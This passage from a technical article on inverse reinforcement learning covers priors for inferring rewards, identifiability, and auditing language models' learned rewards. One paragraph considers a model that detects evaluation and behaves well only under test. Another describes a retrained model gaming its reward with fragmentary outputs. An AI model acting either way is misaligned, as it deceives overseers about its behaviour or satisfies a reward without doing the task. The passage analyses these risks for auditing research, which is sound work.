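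The prior alone gives a variance of σ₀²|φ|², so the variance should correlate with distance about as strongly before the auditor has seen any pairs. The audit's correlation needs to exceed that baseline. The variance can still be useful for flagging unfamiliar text, but an auditor could do the same by measuring distance, without inferring a reward.

Another experiment tested whether the audit could detect irrelevant keywords injected into prompts. The audit's uncertainty score reached an AUC of 0.86–0.88, while a score based only on outputs reached about 0.55–0.58. (The AUC is the probability that a random prompt with injected keywords scores higher than a random prompt without them, so 0.5 is chance.) This is a large improvement, and it could help an auditor find inputs that need a closer look. A fairer comparison would include a score based on distance from the training data, because an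 odd keyword also makes a text unusual.

The experiment doesn't show that the audit exposes shortcuts, although Bou and colleagues suggest it does. A learned shortcut is a pattern that the training pairs contained, such as a phrase that the expert uses more often, so it won't look unfamiliar. To test for shortcuts, one could plant a keyword in most of the expert's training completions and check whether the audit reveals that the inferred reward depends on it.

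### Retraining a model with the inferred reward

The best evidence in the paper comes from retraining the baseline with PPO, using the posterior mean as the reward. With the mean from any of rounds 2 to 5, toxicity on held-out prompts fell about as much as it did with the true reward. The round 1 mean failed as a reward because the model learned to avoid toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And", which lost the topic or stopped abruptly, and its final toxicity was also worse.

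Retraining is a much harder test than contraction. Reinforcement learning searches for completions with high reward, including ones unlike any in the original pairs, so it tends to find and exploit errors in the weights. A reward fitted to randomly shuffled pairs would also have a narrow posterior, but training on it shouldn't reproduce the effect of the true reward. The retraining result therefore supports the claim that the later rewards captured a usable objective for reducing toxicity.

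The result doesn't show that a narrower posterior caused the improvement. PPO used only the posterior mean, so posteriors with the same mean but very different widths would have produced the same training reward. The later means also drew on more pairs and more optimisation steps, which may fully explain the improvement. The result also doesn't show that only the inferred reward would have worked.

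Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) obtained similar results without a posterior in *Insights from the Inverse*, an earlier paper that shares several authors with *The Alignment Auditor*. It looks for a single reward that separates a detoxified model's outputs from toxic ones by a wide margin, using two small Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. After retraining with the inferred reward, the larger model gave toxic outputs 6.11% of the time, compared with 6.08% after retraining with the original reward and 6.77% before retraining. For the smaller model, the figures in the same order were 4.05%, 4.19% and 5.59%.

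The same paper shows that several rewards can fit. Training the smaller model's reward for 60 epochs (training passes) produced 60 versions. Eight of them classified toxic text about equally well, with F1 scores above 0.80. Some penalised toxic text more heavily, while others gave larger rewards to harmless text. Joselowitz and colleagues regard this variety as a strength, because each version may reflect a different human preference and a developer can choose among them.

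Reading the eight versions as different values goes too far, because the loss leaves the constant term undetermined. Adding a constant can turn a reward function that mostly gives toxic text negative scores into one that mostly gives harmless text positive scores. In one failed run, the average reward was 406 for harmless text and 407 for toxic text, and the 400 they share is meaningless. The scale of the rewards also depends on when training stops. The eight versions may differ in other ways, but an analyst should remove the constant and the scale before interpreting them as different values. All eight come from one training run, so they don't represent the full range of reward functions that fit the data.

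Beigi and colleagues compared their inferred rewards with the true ones. They trained experts on five known reward models and trained a neural network to tell each expert's responses from the baseline's. Across the five, the rank correlation between inferred and true rewards was 0.81–0.89, and both rewards scored the same response higher in 83.8–87.8% of pairs. This agreement can reach 100%, so these percentages aren't comparable with the 75.2% for guessing which model wrote a completion. Increasing the data from 5,000 to 50,000 pairs raised the rank correlation from 0.79 to 0.89, an improvement that more data didn't guarantee.

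Their retrained models were also close to the experts. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, the retrained models won 45.8–49.2% of the time, where 50% would mean that the judge couldn't tell which was better. In their comparison of methods, the retrained model's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the expert was 0.024, which is less impressive than it looks because the untouched baseline's was only 0.046. Direct preference optimisation, which trains the model on the pairs without first inferring a separate reward, came closer still, with a divergence of 0.018 and a win rate of 49.6%, so matching the expert's behaviour doesn't require an explicit reward. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge the identifiability problem and aim only for a reward that faithfully explains the change in behaviour.

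### From test models to real audits

All three methods need samples from a baseline as well as from the expert. An outside auditor of a commercial model is less likely to have access to the baseline than the developer's own auditors, and substituting a different one would change the inferred reward.

The helpfulness experiment in *The Alignment Auditor*, which again had a known reward for comparison, shows that the method isn't limited to toxicity. But Bou and colleagues' claims about behaviour after retraining mainly concern toxicity. They acknowledge that a classifier is only a stand-in for human judgement and that they tested only small and medium-sized models.

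Real models may also lack a single stable reward to recover. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) fits a choice model to language models' decisions about medical diagnoses and infers how heavily each language model penalises different errors. Adding an explicit probability to the prompt changed the implied penalties substantially and made the models more decisive, even with the same clinical evidence. An audit of such a model therefore describes its behaviour under one style of prompt. The auditor could not learn the rest by asking the models about their penalties, because they often misreported the ones their decisions implied.

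A model that can detect when it is being evaluated creates a worse problem. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the usual identifiability results don't apply to such a model, because they assume that the agent's policy doesn't depend on how the observer collects the data. Suppose a model is polite whenever it detects a test. Pairs collected during the test could produce a narrow posterior, accurate held-out predictions and a retrained model that is also polite, without showing how the original model behaves elsewhere. The experiments on known rewards can't measure this risk, because their experts weren't trained to behave differently under test.

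### The suggestion of a sparsity prior

Bou and colleagues write that a reward that is linear in fixed features may be too simple for complex behaviour, and that poor features can hide what the expert is responding to. They propose richer features and non-linear rewards. To improve identifiability, they also suggest replacing the isotropic Gaussian with a structured prior, such as a sparsity prior that learns which features matter.

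There is some evidence that a short list of objectives can describe a language model's training reward. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) approximates such rewards by a weighted sum of a few objectives written in plain language. Another language model compares responses from successive stages of training and proposes candidate objectives, and the method keeps the one that best explains the part of the reward that earlier objectives don't. These sums captured more than 90% of the behaviour of popular open reward models. This problem is easier than the audit's because the method has access to the reward scores and the intermediate versions of the model.

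Their objectives also differ from the audit's features. "Conciseness" may be a single item on a list of objectives but involve thousands of coordinates in a language model's internal state. If a concept points equally along all 2,048 coordinates, a weight vector of length 1 in that direction has entries of only about 0.022. A sparsity prior on the raw coordinates would penalize this reward, even though it depends on just one concept. Beigi and colleagues instead use a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each internal state as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. People can label many of these features by reading the texts that activate them most. But the dictionary has far more features than the internal state has coordinates, so the data leave the weights undetermined in even more directions, and there the result depends on the prior.

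## Choose a different prior when more is known

A sparsity prior is one of several ways to use knowledge that the isotropic Gaussian does not encode. The neighbour who watches the commuter, for instance, knows that few people want a longer drive.

### Known signs

Suppose the driver takes the river road on 15 mornings out of 20, with α = 1. That road takes two minutes longer and has the river, so its feature difference is (2, 1). Under the prior N(0, I), the most probable weights are a multiple of (2, 1), about (0.42, 0.21). With these weights, the driver enjoys every extra minute and likes the river half as much as a minute of delay.

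A Gaussian with a nonzero mean m and its own covariance matrix S₀ avoids this. The most probable weights become

θ = m + αS₀ Σ (1 − pᵢ) Δφᵢ

so the estimate starts from m instead of zero. Let the weight on minutes have mean −1 and standard deviation 0.5, and let the weight on the river keep its N(0, 1) prior. The same 20 mornings then give (−0.31, 1.38), a driver for whom the river is worth about four and a half minutes. The choices still determine only 2θ₁ + θ₂, so this exchange rate depends heavily on the prior. But it now depends on something the neighbour believes.

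If the weight on minutes is certain to be negative, one can use a half-Gaussian prior, which gives positive weights a density of zero. This prior still peaks at zero, and here the most probable weights are (0, 0.88), which would mean that delay doesn't matter. The posterior mean is a better summary because its weight on minutes is always negative. Under a half-Gaussian, no evidence can make that weight positive, whereas the shifted Gaussian leaves a 2.3% chance that the driver likes long drives.

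One-sided priors can also limit an undetermined direction. For the cyclist who always took the shaded, quiet route, a prior with σ₀ = 10 put the sum of the two weights at about 6.4. With the sum fixed at that value, the 95% range for the shade weight runs from −10.6 to 17.1. If neither weight can be negative, the shade weight must lie between 0 and 6.4.

In *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (2011), Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis use a Beta distribution for each state and action, which keeps every expected reward between 0 and 1. When each state and action has its own reward and the task never ends, requiring rewards to be non-negative doesn't limit which behaviour can be optimal, because adding a constant to every reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged. Constraining the signs of feature weights, however, assumes something substantive about the agent.

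### Few important features

The Laplace prior gives each weight the density

p(θⱼ) = (1/2b) exp(−|θⱼ|/b)

where b sets the scale. The most probable value of a weight is exactly zero unless the data pull it away from zero with a force of more than 1/b, where the force is the slope of the log-likelihood.

These zeros can rest on very little evidence. In the altered route example, 19 of the cyclist's 20 choices favour a shaded, quiet route and one favours shade alone. With α = 1 and a prior variance of 1 on each weight, the Gaussian gives (1.43, 1.24, 0) and the Laplace gives (2.58, 0, 0). Under the Laplace, one choice out of 20 is enough to set the estimated weight on quiet to zero. The full Laplace posterior does not rule quiet out in this way, since it is continuous and gives no probability to a weight of exactly zero.

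The form of Ng and Russell's 2000 algorithm explains why its answer is the most probable one under a Laplace prior, as Ramachandran and Amir proved. The algorithm adds up, over all states, the gap in value between the observed action and the next best one. It then subtracts λ times the sum of the absolute rewards, and picks the reward function with the highest total. The subtracted term is the logarithm of a Laplace prior with scale 1/λ, apart from a constant. The gap acts as the log-likelihood, since observed actions are more probable the further they are ahead of the alternatives. (The match is loose for the Boltzmann rule, whose log-likelihood levels off as the gap grows.)

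*Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2011) provides some evidence for the Laplace prior. Its test world, objectworld, is a 32 × 32 grid scattered with coloured objects, where the reward depends only on the distances to objects of two particular outer colours. With binary distance features, there are 128 features for two colours and 768 for twelve. Adding a Laplace prior to maximum-entropy IRL improved its results, but it remained limited because the true reward wasn't linear in the features.

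Sparsity can also apply to the structure of a reward. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024) infer rewards that depend on history, such as a reward for reaching the office only after collecting coffee. They represent such a reward as a small machine with internal states, and their prior favours transitions that give no reward and leave the internal state unchanged. With three internal states and possible rewards of 0 and 1, their settings divide the prior probability by three for each extra transition that gives a reward, and by three again for each that changes the state. Learners trained on the inferred rewards did at least as well as the noisy experts in three gridworlds, scoring 0.68 against 0.55 in the coffee task. Topper and colleagues chose this prior after early trials with a uniform one, but they give no figures comparing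 the two. They also raise the likelihood, but not the prior, to the power 1/T, with a final T between 50 and 300, so the prior has far more influence than it would under Bayes' rule.

Shehab and colleagues study rewards that change over time, which are even more ambiguous because every time step has its own reward function. One of their priors assumes that the reward changes as few times as possible. Their algorithm starts at the end of the task, finds the longest final stretch that a single reward function can explain, and then repeats this on the steps before it. They prove that this gives the smallest possible number of changes in polynomial time. In a 5 × 5 gridworld with five true changes, the algorithm recovered all five from the exact policy or from eight million trajectories. It found an average of 3.5 with one million trajectories and 1.1 with 200,000.

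Their other prior prefers rewards built from the fewest features, without specifying the features in advance. If the reward functions for all time steps are the columns of a matrix, this means minimising the matrix's rank. Rank is hard to minimise directly, so they minimise the sum of the singular values instead. They then tested whether the learned rewards transferred to gridworlds with new obstacles or sticky cells, using the average log-likelihood of behaviour that was optimal for the true reward:

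| Source of the policy | New obstacles | Sticky cells |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| Fewest features | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| Earlier method for changing rewards | −1.355 | −1.278 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL with one constant reward | −1.324 | −1.328 |

The last method was bound to perform poorly because the true reward changed. Each of Shehab and colleagues' methods returns a single reward function, so an analyst who wants to know how much ambiguity remains has to assess it separately.

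### Similar states with similar rewards

An isotropic prior on weights already implies that states with similar features have similar rewards, but only through a linear formula. A Gaussian process drops the formula. It is a Gaussian prior on the rewards of all states at once, with a covariance that depends on how similar the states are. Levine and colleagues use

k(x, x′) = β exp(−½ Σ λⱼ(xⱼ − x′ⱼ)²)

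where x and x′ are the features of two states, β is the prior variance of a reward and λⱼ is the relevance of feature j. If λⱼ is 1 and two states differ by 1 in that feature alone, their rewards have a correlation of 0.61. At a difference of 3, the correlation is 0.01. If λⱼ is 0, the feature has no effect. The method learns the relevances from the demonstrations, with a penalty of Σ log(λⱼ + 1) that pushes most of them towards zero.

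In objectworld, 16 demonstrations of eight steps each were enough to learn rewards that led to policies as good as those from the true reward. This held in new random worlds and as the number of distracting colours grew. The test favours a nonlinear method because Levine and colleagues chose a nonlinear reward. Their method's search can also stop at a local optimum, so it is reassuring when several restarts agree. But the method keeps only the most probable rewards and relevances, so this agreement doesn't measure the ambiguity in the reward.

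When states are lists of yes-or-no facts, an Ising prior, borrowed from the physics of magnets, is an alternative. Ramachandran and Amir give it the form

p(R) ∝ exp(−J Σ R(s)R(s′) − H Σ R(s))

where the first sum runs over pairs of states that differ in one fact. In this form, a negative J makes neighbouring rewards tend to have the same sign, and H makes rewards in general higher or lower. For two neighbours with rewards of 1 or −1, setting J = −0.5 and H = 0 gives a 73% probability that they match. The rewards need upper and lower limits, since the density would otherwise grow without bound.

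Ramachandran and Amir tested the Ising prior on adventure games in which an agent collects treasure and avoids guards and traps. Once the agent has the treasure, it no longer matters whether a door is locked, so two states that differ only in the lock should have similar rewards. They generated dungeons and filled them with objects from a database of common-sense knowledge. The Ising prior recovered the rewards significantly more accurately than the uniform or Gaussian prior. Ramachandran and Amir measured accuracy as distance from the true rewards, so the experiment doesn't show whether the resulting policies were better.

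### Related experts and tasks

Data from other people can help with directions that one person's choices leave undetermined. A hierarchical prior assumes that the experts' weights come from a common distribution, which is itself unknown. In Gaussian form:

μ ~ N(0, σ₀²I), θₘ ~ N(μ, τ²I)

Here μ is the population average, θₘ holds the weights of expert m, and τ measures how much experts differ. If τ is zero, all experts share one reward function, and if it is very large, each expert has to be analysed alone. Suppose many other cyclists have chosen between gravel and paved routes, and their weights on gravel average −1 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Our cyclist has never faced that choice, but the prior on her gravel weight is now −1 ± 0.5 instead of 0 ± 1. This prior is reasonable if she resembles the others, but her own choices can't show whether she does.

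Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, apply the same idea to whole reward functions, and also let the experts' inverse temperatures share a distribution. They drew related tasks at random and gave each algorithm a 50-step demonstration of each task. A model with one shared reward function produced better policies than the demonstrators', and the hierarchical model did clearly better still. Its advantage grew with the number of demonstrations, while the shared-reward model slowly got worse. The tasks came from the kind of hierarchy that the hierarchical model assumes, so the gain may be smaller for real groups of people.

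### Direction without length

If the observer fixes the length of θ at 1 because α is unknown, the natural prior is a uniform distribution on the unit sphere, which makes every direction equally likely.

This is the isotropic Gaussian with the length removed. Write θ = ru, where r is the length and u has length 1. A small region of space has volume r^(d−1) dr du, so the Gaussian gives it a probability proportional to

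exp(−r²/(2σ₀²)) r^(d−1) dr × du

The first factor depends only on the length, and the second is the same for every direction, so the direction is uniform and independent of the length. With 2,048 features, the length is about 45.3σ₀ with a standard deviation of only 0.7σ₀, so the two priors are nearly the same.

The spherical prior still requires choosing a scale, because α now needs its own prior. For the auditor with 2,048 features and independent completions, α has to be about 1.06 to give the log-odds a standard deviation of 1.5. Setting σ₀ = 0.023 gave the same standard deviation when α was 1. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf similarly separate the reward from α, using a Dirichlet prior that makes the rewards non-negative and sum to one.

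Fixing the length rules out θ = 0, the most probable answer under a zero-mean Gaussian when the expert is perfectly optimal, but it also means the weights are no longer independent. If shade and quiet each have a weight of 0.7, the weight on gravel can't exceed 0.14 in size, even if the cyclist never faced a choice involving gravel.

### Equal chances for every policy

Like the isotropic Gaussian, a uniform prior over rewards between −1 and 1 favours some policies over others, as *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) demonstrates. In the paper's example, an agent in state 1 can stay or move to state 2, and both actions in state 2 keep it there. With a discount factor close to 1, the agent should stay in state 1 only if staying has a higher reward than either action in state 2. Staying there and preferring the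 first action in state 2 therefore requires three independent rewards to fall in one particular order, which has a probability of 1/6. Each of the two policies that leave state 1 has a probability of 1/3, so the four policies are not equally likely. The isotropic Gaussian gives the same probabilities because only the order of the rewards matters.

Their replacement starts from the fact that any reward for which a policy is optimal has the form

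R(s, a) = V(s) − γE[V(s′)] + A(s, a)

where A(s, a) is zero for the policy's own action and at most zero for the others. Lazzati and Metelli limit the sizes of V and A instead of the size of R, and give equal density to all the rewards that qualify. For a perfectly optimal expert, they also adjust the limit on V for each policy, to cancel the stretching that occurs when V is converted into R. Every deterministic policy then has the same prior probability.

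The average of the rewards that fit the expert, called the centroid, has a simple formula because V averages to zero, leaving only the advantages. After rescaling, the centroid for a perfectly optimal expert is 1 for the expert's action in each state it visits and 0 for any other action there. For a maximum-entropy expert it is log π(a | s), and for a Boltzmann expert it is log π(a | s) minus the logarithm of the highest action probability in that state. In the optimal case, if the expert visits 30 states and reaches each with a probability of at least 0.1, 64 sufficiently long trajectories are enough to find the centroid exactly with 95% confidence.

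The first formula is the reward of an agent that values following its policy for its own sake, and the second is the reward of a maximum-entropy expert that doesn't care about the future. Treating policies even-handedly has removed everything from the reward except the policy itself. In the two-state world with A and B, the centroid gives a reward of 1 for moving out of A and 1 for staying in B. This reward works well if the move starts to fail nine times in ten, because the agent keeps trying. But if the effects of the two actions in A are swapped, so that "move" leaves the agent in A, the agent receives 1 per step for choosing "move" and never reaches B.

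Lazzati and Metelli's simulations show the same tendency. They took experts on a 10 × 10 grid, then planned with the centroid on a grid where each arrow moved the agent the opposite way. The resulting policies repeated each expert's actions in the states that expert had visited. The simulations illustrate this behaviour but don't test whether it serves the experts' true goals.

A prior that is balanced in one environment can also become unbalanced in a new one, and the method so far handles only problems small enough to list every state. The bias it corrects also depends on the environment. Lazzati and Metelli prove that, for optimal experts, the ordinary uniform prior favors no deterministic policy over another when averaged over random transition probabilities.

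Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf offer a more flexible alternative, which puts one prior on policies and another on how far the expert falls short of optimal. For each policy and shortfall, it spreads probability evenly over the reward functions consistent with both. An observer can then directly give more probability to the behaviours that seem more likely.

### A known reward for one action

Potential shaping leaves one free number per state, so knowing one reward per state is enough to remove it. Economists call this the anchor-action assumption. Kang gives the proof by Magnac and Thesmar for a noisy expert with α = 1, known dynamics and a known discount factor. Let aₛ be the action in state s whose reward is known to be zero. The logarithm of its probability is Q(s, aₛ) − V(s), and its Q-value is just the discounted value of the next state, so

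V(s) = γE[V(s′) | s, aₛ] − log π(aₛ | s)

Each state has one such equation, and together they have a single solution. Once V is known, the choice probabilities give every Q-value, and subtracting γE[V(s′)] from each leaves the rewards. In John Rust's model of bus maintenance, the anchor is engine replacement, whose cost comes from outside the behavioural data.

A false anchor fits the behaviour just as well as a true one. In the two-state world, suppose the observer correctly fixes the reward for staying in A at 0, but fixes the reward for leaving B at −5 when it is really 0. The only reward function that then fits the behaviour gives 4.5 for moving to B, 0.5 for staying there and −5 for leaving. This is the shaped table that led the agent to abandon B when the move from A became unreliable.

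Kang calls the anchor "a *normalization*, not a restriction", which is fair if the reward only has to explain or reproduce behaviour in the original environment. But predictions for a new environment depend on whether the anchor is true. If the anchor is wrong by the same amount in every state, the error is harmless in a task that never ends, since it adds the same constant to every reward. For example, the best maintenance plan doesn't change if the engine's assumed cost is too low by the same amount for every bus. If the error grows with mileage, it makes the other rewards wrong too. An analyst who knows the anchor only roughly can give it a narrow Gaussian instead of a fixed value, so that the posterior includes this uncertainty.

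### The case for the isotropic Gaussian

An isotropic Gaussian prior requires justifying only one number, its width. With pairwise choices and a known α, the posterior has a single peak and a covariance that is easy to compute. Directions that the data don't determine keep their prior width, so the ambiguity is easy to see. Each alternative adds assumptions that the data may be unable to check, and a wrong assumption can do more damage than a vague prior. The isotropic prior is a sensible starting point when the weights apply to thousands of coordinates of a language model's internal state and an auditor has no opinion about any single weight.

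The objection that a Gaussian prior discards knowledge is much stronger when the features have known meanings. For example, if one feature measures delay, someone using this prior may infer that a driver enjoys delay, even though common sense correctly suggests that the driver dislikes it.

A Gaussian with a different mean and covariance can express much of what people know while keeping most of the computational advantages. The mean can encode the likely signs of the weights, and the covariance can encode their typical sizes and similarities. Any such prior N(m, S₀) becomes isotropic after the change of variables z = S₀^(−½)(θ − m). Each Δφ is then replaced by S₀^(½)Δφ, and the known quantity αmᵀΔφ, computed with the original Δφ, is added to the log-odds. The earlier checks for undetermined directions then apply to z. It seems best to try such a Gaussian first and to use the other priors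 only when the knowledge behind them is firm.

| What the analyst knows | Prior | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Only the typical size of a weight | N(0, σ₀²I) | Implausible signs when features have meanings |
| The likely sign or value of a weight | N(m, S₀) | The mean decides what the data leave open |
| The certain sign of a weight | Half-Gaussian | No evidence can reverse it |
| Few features matter | Laplace | Zeros that rest on very little evidence |
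| The reward rarely changes, or uses few unknown features | Fewest changes or lowest rank | One answer, with no measure of ambiguity |
| Similar states have similar rewards | Gaussian process, or Ising for yes-or-no facts | A poor measure of similarity |
| Experts or tasks are related | Hierarchical | The expert of interest may be unusual |
| Only the direction of θ matters | Uniform on the unit sphere, with a prior on α | Weights are no longer independent |
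| No policy should have a head start | Uniform over bounded values and advantages | Copies actions instead of inferring goals |
| One action's reward in every state | Fix that reward | Errors that vary between states spread to other rewards |

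## Gather more evidence, or act under the ambiguity that remains

Each of these priors makes an assumption about what the behaviour leaves undetermined. Only a new kind of evidence can replace that assumption. For example, θ₁ − θ₂ keeps its prior variance of 2 however often the cyclist who chose the shaded, quiet route 16 times out of 20 repeats that choice.

Twenty choices between a shaded, noisy route and a sunny, quiet one would be far more useful. The feature difference is then (1, −1, 0). If she splits these choices evenly, the precision along the difference rises from 1 to 1 + 20 × ¼ × 2 = 11, so the variance of θ₁ − θ₂ falls from 2 to 2/11, or about 0.18. The estimated difference is still zero, but it now rests on her choices. (This again assumes that α is 1.)

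### The same reward in a second setting

When choices have long-term consequences, a second environment can play the part of a new comparison. Cao and colleagues, whose theorem for a single environment leaves one free number per state, also prove that two settings can be enough. Suppose two noisy experts share a reward but have different discount factors or face different transition probabilities. A false reward fits both only if it is a shaped version of the true one in both settings at once. There must then be two functions of the state, w and w̃, such that

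w(s) − γE[w(s′)] = w̃(s) − γ̃Ẽ[w̃(s′)] for every state and action

where the tildes mark the second setting. If this equation forces at least one of the functions to be constant, the two experts' policies determine the reward up to an added constant.

The two-state world meets this condition when one expert has a discount factor of 0.9 and the other 0.5. The equations for staying give 0.1w = 0.5w̃ in each state, so w̃ = 0.2w. The equation for moving out of A is then

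w(A) − 0.9w(B) = 0.2w(A) − 0.1w(B)

which gives w(A) = w(B). The original and shaped reward tables, which predict identical behaviour at γ = 0.9, now come apart. With α = 1, the less patient expert moves out of A with probability 0.62 under the original table and 0.92 under the shaped one. Watching the same expert after the move from A starts to fail nine times in ten would also settle the matter.

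Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turn this condition into a rank test in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For each action, they place the matrix I − γ₁T₁ beside I − γ₂T₂, where T₁ and T₂ hold that action's transition probabilities in the two settings, and then stack the results for all actions. With |S| states, the reward is determined up to a constant exactly when the stacked matrix has rank 2|S| − 1. In the two-state world, the matrix is 4 × 4 and must have rank 3. Discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5 give that rank, while two experts in identical settings give only rank 2. The test extends to more experts and to linear rewards, where using fewer features makes identification easier.

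These results assume that the experts share one reward and that the observer knows their full policies, inverse temperatures and discount factors, as well as the transitions. The data can sometimes show that an assumption is false. In the two-state world, two experts' choices place four constraints on three identifiable numbers, so there may be no common reward that fits them.

Estimation error is also a problem. Cao and colleagues note that the recovered reward is unstable if the system of equations is nearly degenerate, which they measure by the ratio of its largest singular value to its second smallest. (The smallest is always zero because of the constant.) Rolland and colleagues warn that small errors in the transition probabilities can change the matrix's rank, so a matrix built from estimates may pass the test when the true matrix would fail.

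Some ambiguity remains no matter how many experts are observed. A commuter can't affect the weather, so adding 5 to every reward on rainy days raises all her options equally and leaves her choices the same in every city and climate. The ambiguity doesn't matter for planning her route, but it does for predicting whether she would move to a drier city. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is never identifiable, even up to a constant, when some part of the state evolves independently of the agent's actions and the rest of the state. They also give a condition for a weaker goal than identifying the reward, which is that any reward that fits two experts yields an optimal policy in a third environment.

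### Environments that the observer designs

Amin and Singh ask how much an observer could learn by choosing the environments. They assume that the expert is perfectly optimal and that the reward depends only on the state and isn't constant. An observer with complete control over the transitions can first let the expert choose between pairs of states, as in a knockout tournament, to find the best and worst ones. In every other state, the expert then chooses between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states. If it prefers a gamble with a 50% chance of the best state, the reward for staying is less than halfway between the worst and best rewards, and the next gamble offers a 25% chance.

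Each experiment puts such a question in every state at once, so the number of experiments grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error. For 100 states and an error of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 20 experiments are enough. The reward's scale and shift remain undetermined, as they must when the expert is optimal.

Few observers have that much control. A psychologist can move the walls of a maze but can't make a mouse jump from one corner to another. For observers limited to certain environments, Amin and Singh propose a greedy rule. It compares the least informative outcome of each available environment and picks the environment where that outcome would remove the most volume from the set of compatible rewards. Any prior, including a Gaussian, can serve as the measure of volume. Amin and Singh prove that the rule nearly matches the best guarantee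 possible with n experiments if the observer can run more than n experiments, by a logarithmic factor.

Their simulations used 10 × 10 mazes in which one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. Even the best reward estimate from a single maze had an error above 5 for at least one square.

### Choosing the next question

For pairwise choices, the observer can rank possible questions by expected information gain. Let p be the probability of one answer under weights drawn from the posterior, and let H be the entropy of a yes-or-no answer in bits. The expected gain is

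H(E[p]) − E[H(p)]

The first term measures how unpredictable the answer is. The second measures how much of that unpredictability comes from noise in the expert's choices and would remain even if the observer knew the weights. If the expert chooses between two identical routes, the answer is completely unpredictable, but the expected gain is zero because all of the unpredictability is noise.

Information about the weights isn't always useful for the decision at hand. Suppose that the features are now the shaded and quiet fractions of a route and its kilometres of gravel, with the same posterior as before. An assistant has to send the cyclist along a paved route with features (0.9, 0.9, 0) or a gravel route with features (1, 1, 3), and picks the one with the higher estimated reward. Before that, it can ask her to make one choice:

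| Question | Δφ | Expected gain | Expected improvement in her reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original comparison again | (1, 1, 0) | 0.03 bits | 0 |
| Shade or quiet | (1, −1, 0) | 0.22 bits | 0 |
| One kilometre of gravel or none | (0, 0, 1) | 0.14 bits | 0.56 |

The question about shade and quiet gives the most information, but no answer to it could change which route the assistant picks. Knowing the weight on gravel exactly would improve her expected reward by 1.14, and a single answer about gravel would provide about half of that improvement.

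Bajgar and colleagues make a similar distinction for demonstrations. They choose the next demonstration's starting state either to reduce posterior uncertainty or to improve the resulting policy as much as possible.

### Demonstrators who make mistakes

New evidence can come from experts who make mistakes. Suppose one person takes a kilometre of gravel when a paved route is available, another takes the paved route, and the observer knows that each choice earns at most 0.5 less reward than the best one. If both people give gravel the same weight, that weight must lie between −0.5 and 0.5, even though one of them may well have chosen the worse route.

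In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) apply this reasoning to whole policies. The observer declares a limit on how far each demonstrator's policy falls short of optimal, and keeps only the rewards under which every policy stays within its limit. Adding demonstrators can never enlarge this set of compatible rewards. The set must shrink if a new demonstrator spends enough time, relative to its declared limit, on actions that no earlier demonstrator tried. With sufficient coverage, the set can approach the one that an optimal expert would have left, even if no demonstrator is close to optimal.

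They tested this on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. They measured how far the truly optimal policy fell short of the best one under the inferred reward. Going from one demonstrator to 20 reduced this shortfall from 0.389 to 0.043. The shortfall barely changed for a maximum-entropy method fitted to the pooled data, from 0.564 to 0.550, because pooling mostly leads the method to favour what the demonstrators do most often.

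In a second test, each demonstrator could use only one of five arithmetic tools. A language model trained on demonstrations from all five demonstrators ranked a fully correct answer above a nearly correct one 75.2% of the time, up from 63.7% with one demonstrator.

The result depends heavily on the declared limits. A limit that is too strict can exclude the true reward, and Kim and colleagues suggest tuning the limits when nobody knows them. A constant reward also satisfies every limit. To avoid choosing it, they select the reward that most favours the demonstrators over a baseline policy assumed to be much worse, so the choice among the remaining rewards still depends on an assumption.

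### The smallest expected loss

At some point the observer has to act on the posterior as it stands. The result by Ramachandran and Amir that came up earlier, that the policy with the smallest expected loss is the best one for the posterior mean reward, then applies. If V^π(R) is the value of policy π under reward R, and V*(R) is the value of the best policy for R, the loss is V*(R) − V^π(R). Because V^π(R) is linear in R,

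E[V*(R) − V^π(R)] = E[V*(R)] − V^π(E[R])

The first term on the right is the same for every policy, so only the second affects the choice.

This proves the result for the loss in a given state or for the sum of the losses over all states. Ramachandran and Amir state it for every p-norm of the losses, which is too general. For example, someone who wants to keep the largest loss in any state small may prefer a policy whose errors in different states all occur under the same reward function, even if that policy does slightly worse on average.

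The theorem simplifies planning, but the resulting planner ignores all the uncertainty in the posterior. A feature that never varied in the data keeps a mean weight of zero, so the planner treats it as harmless. The gravel route (1, 1, 3) has a mean reward of 1.21 and the paved route (0.9, 0.9, 0) has 1.09, so a planner that uses the mean will accept three kilometres of gravel for slightly more shade and quiet. But the gravel route's reward has a standard deviation of 3.04, almost all of it from gravel. Its reward has about a 35% chance of being below zero, the reward of staying at home, compared with under 1% for the paved route.

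### More cautious rules

A planner can subtract a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean, or guard against the worst reward that remains compatible with the data. A Gaussian posterior doesn't rule out any weights completely, so the worst case needs a boundary, such as the ellipsoid that contains 95% of the posterior probability. With three weights, the lowest reward for a route inside this ellipsoid is 2.8 standard deviations below its mean. The three rules make three different choices:

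| Rule | Paved route | Gravel route | Stay at home | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.09 | 1.21 | 0 | Gravel route |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 0.64 | −1.83 | 0 | Paved route |
| Worst case in the 95% ellipsoid | −0.16 | −7.29 | 0 | Stay at home |

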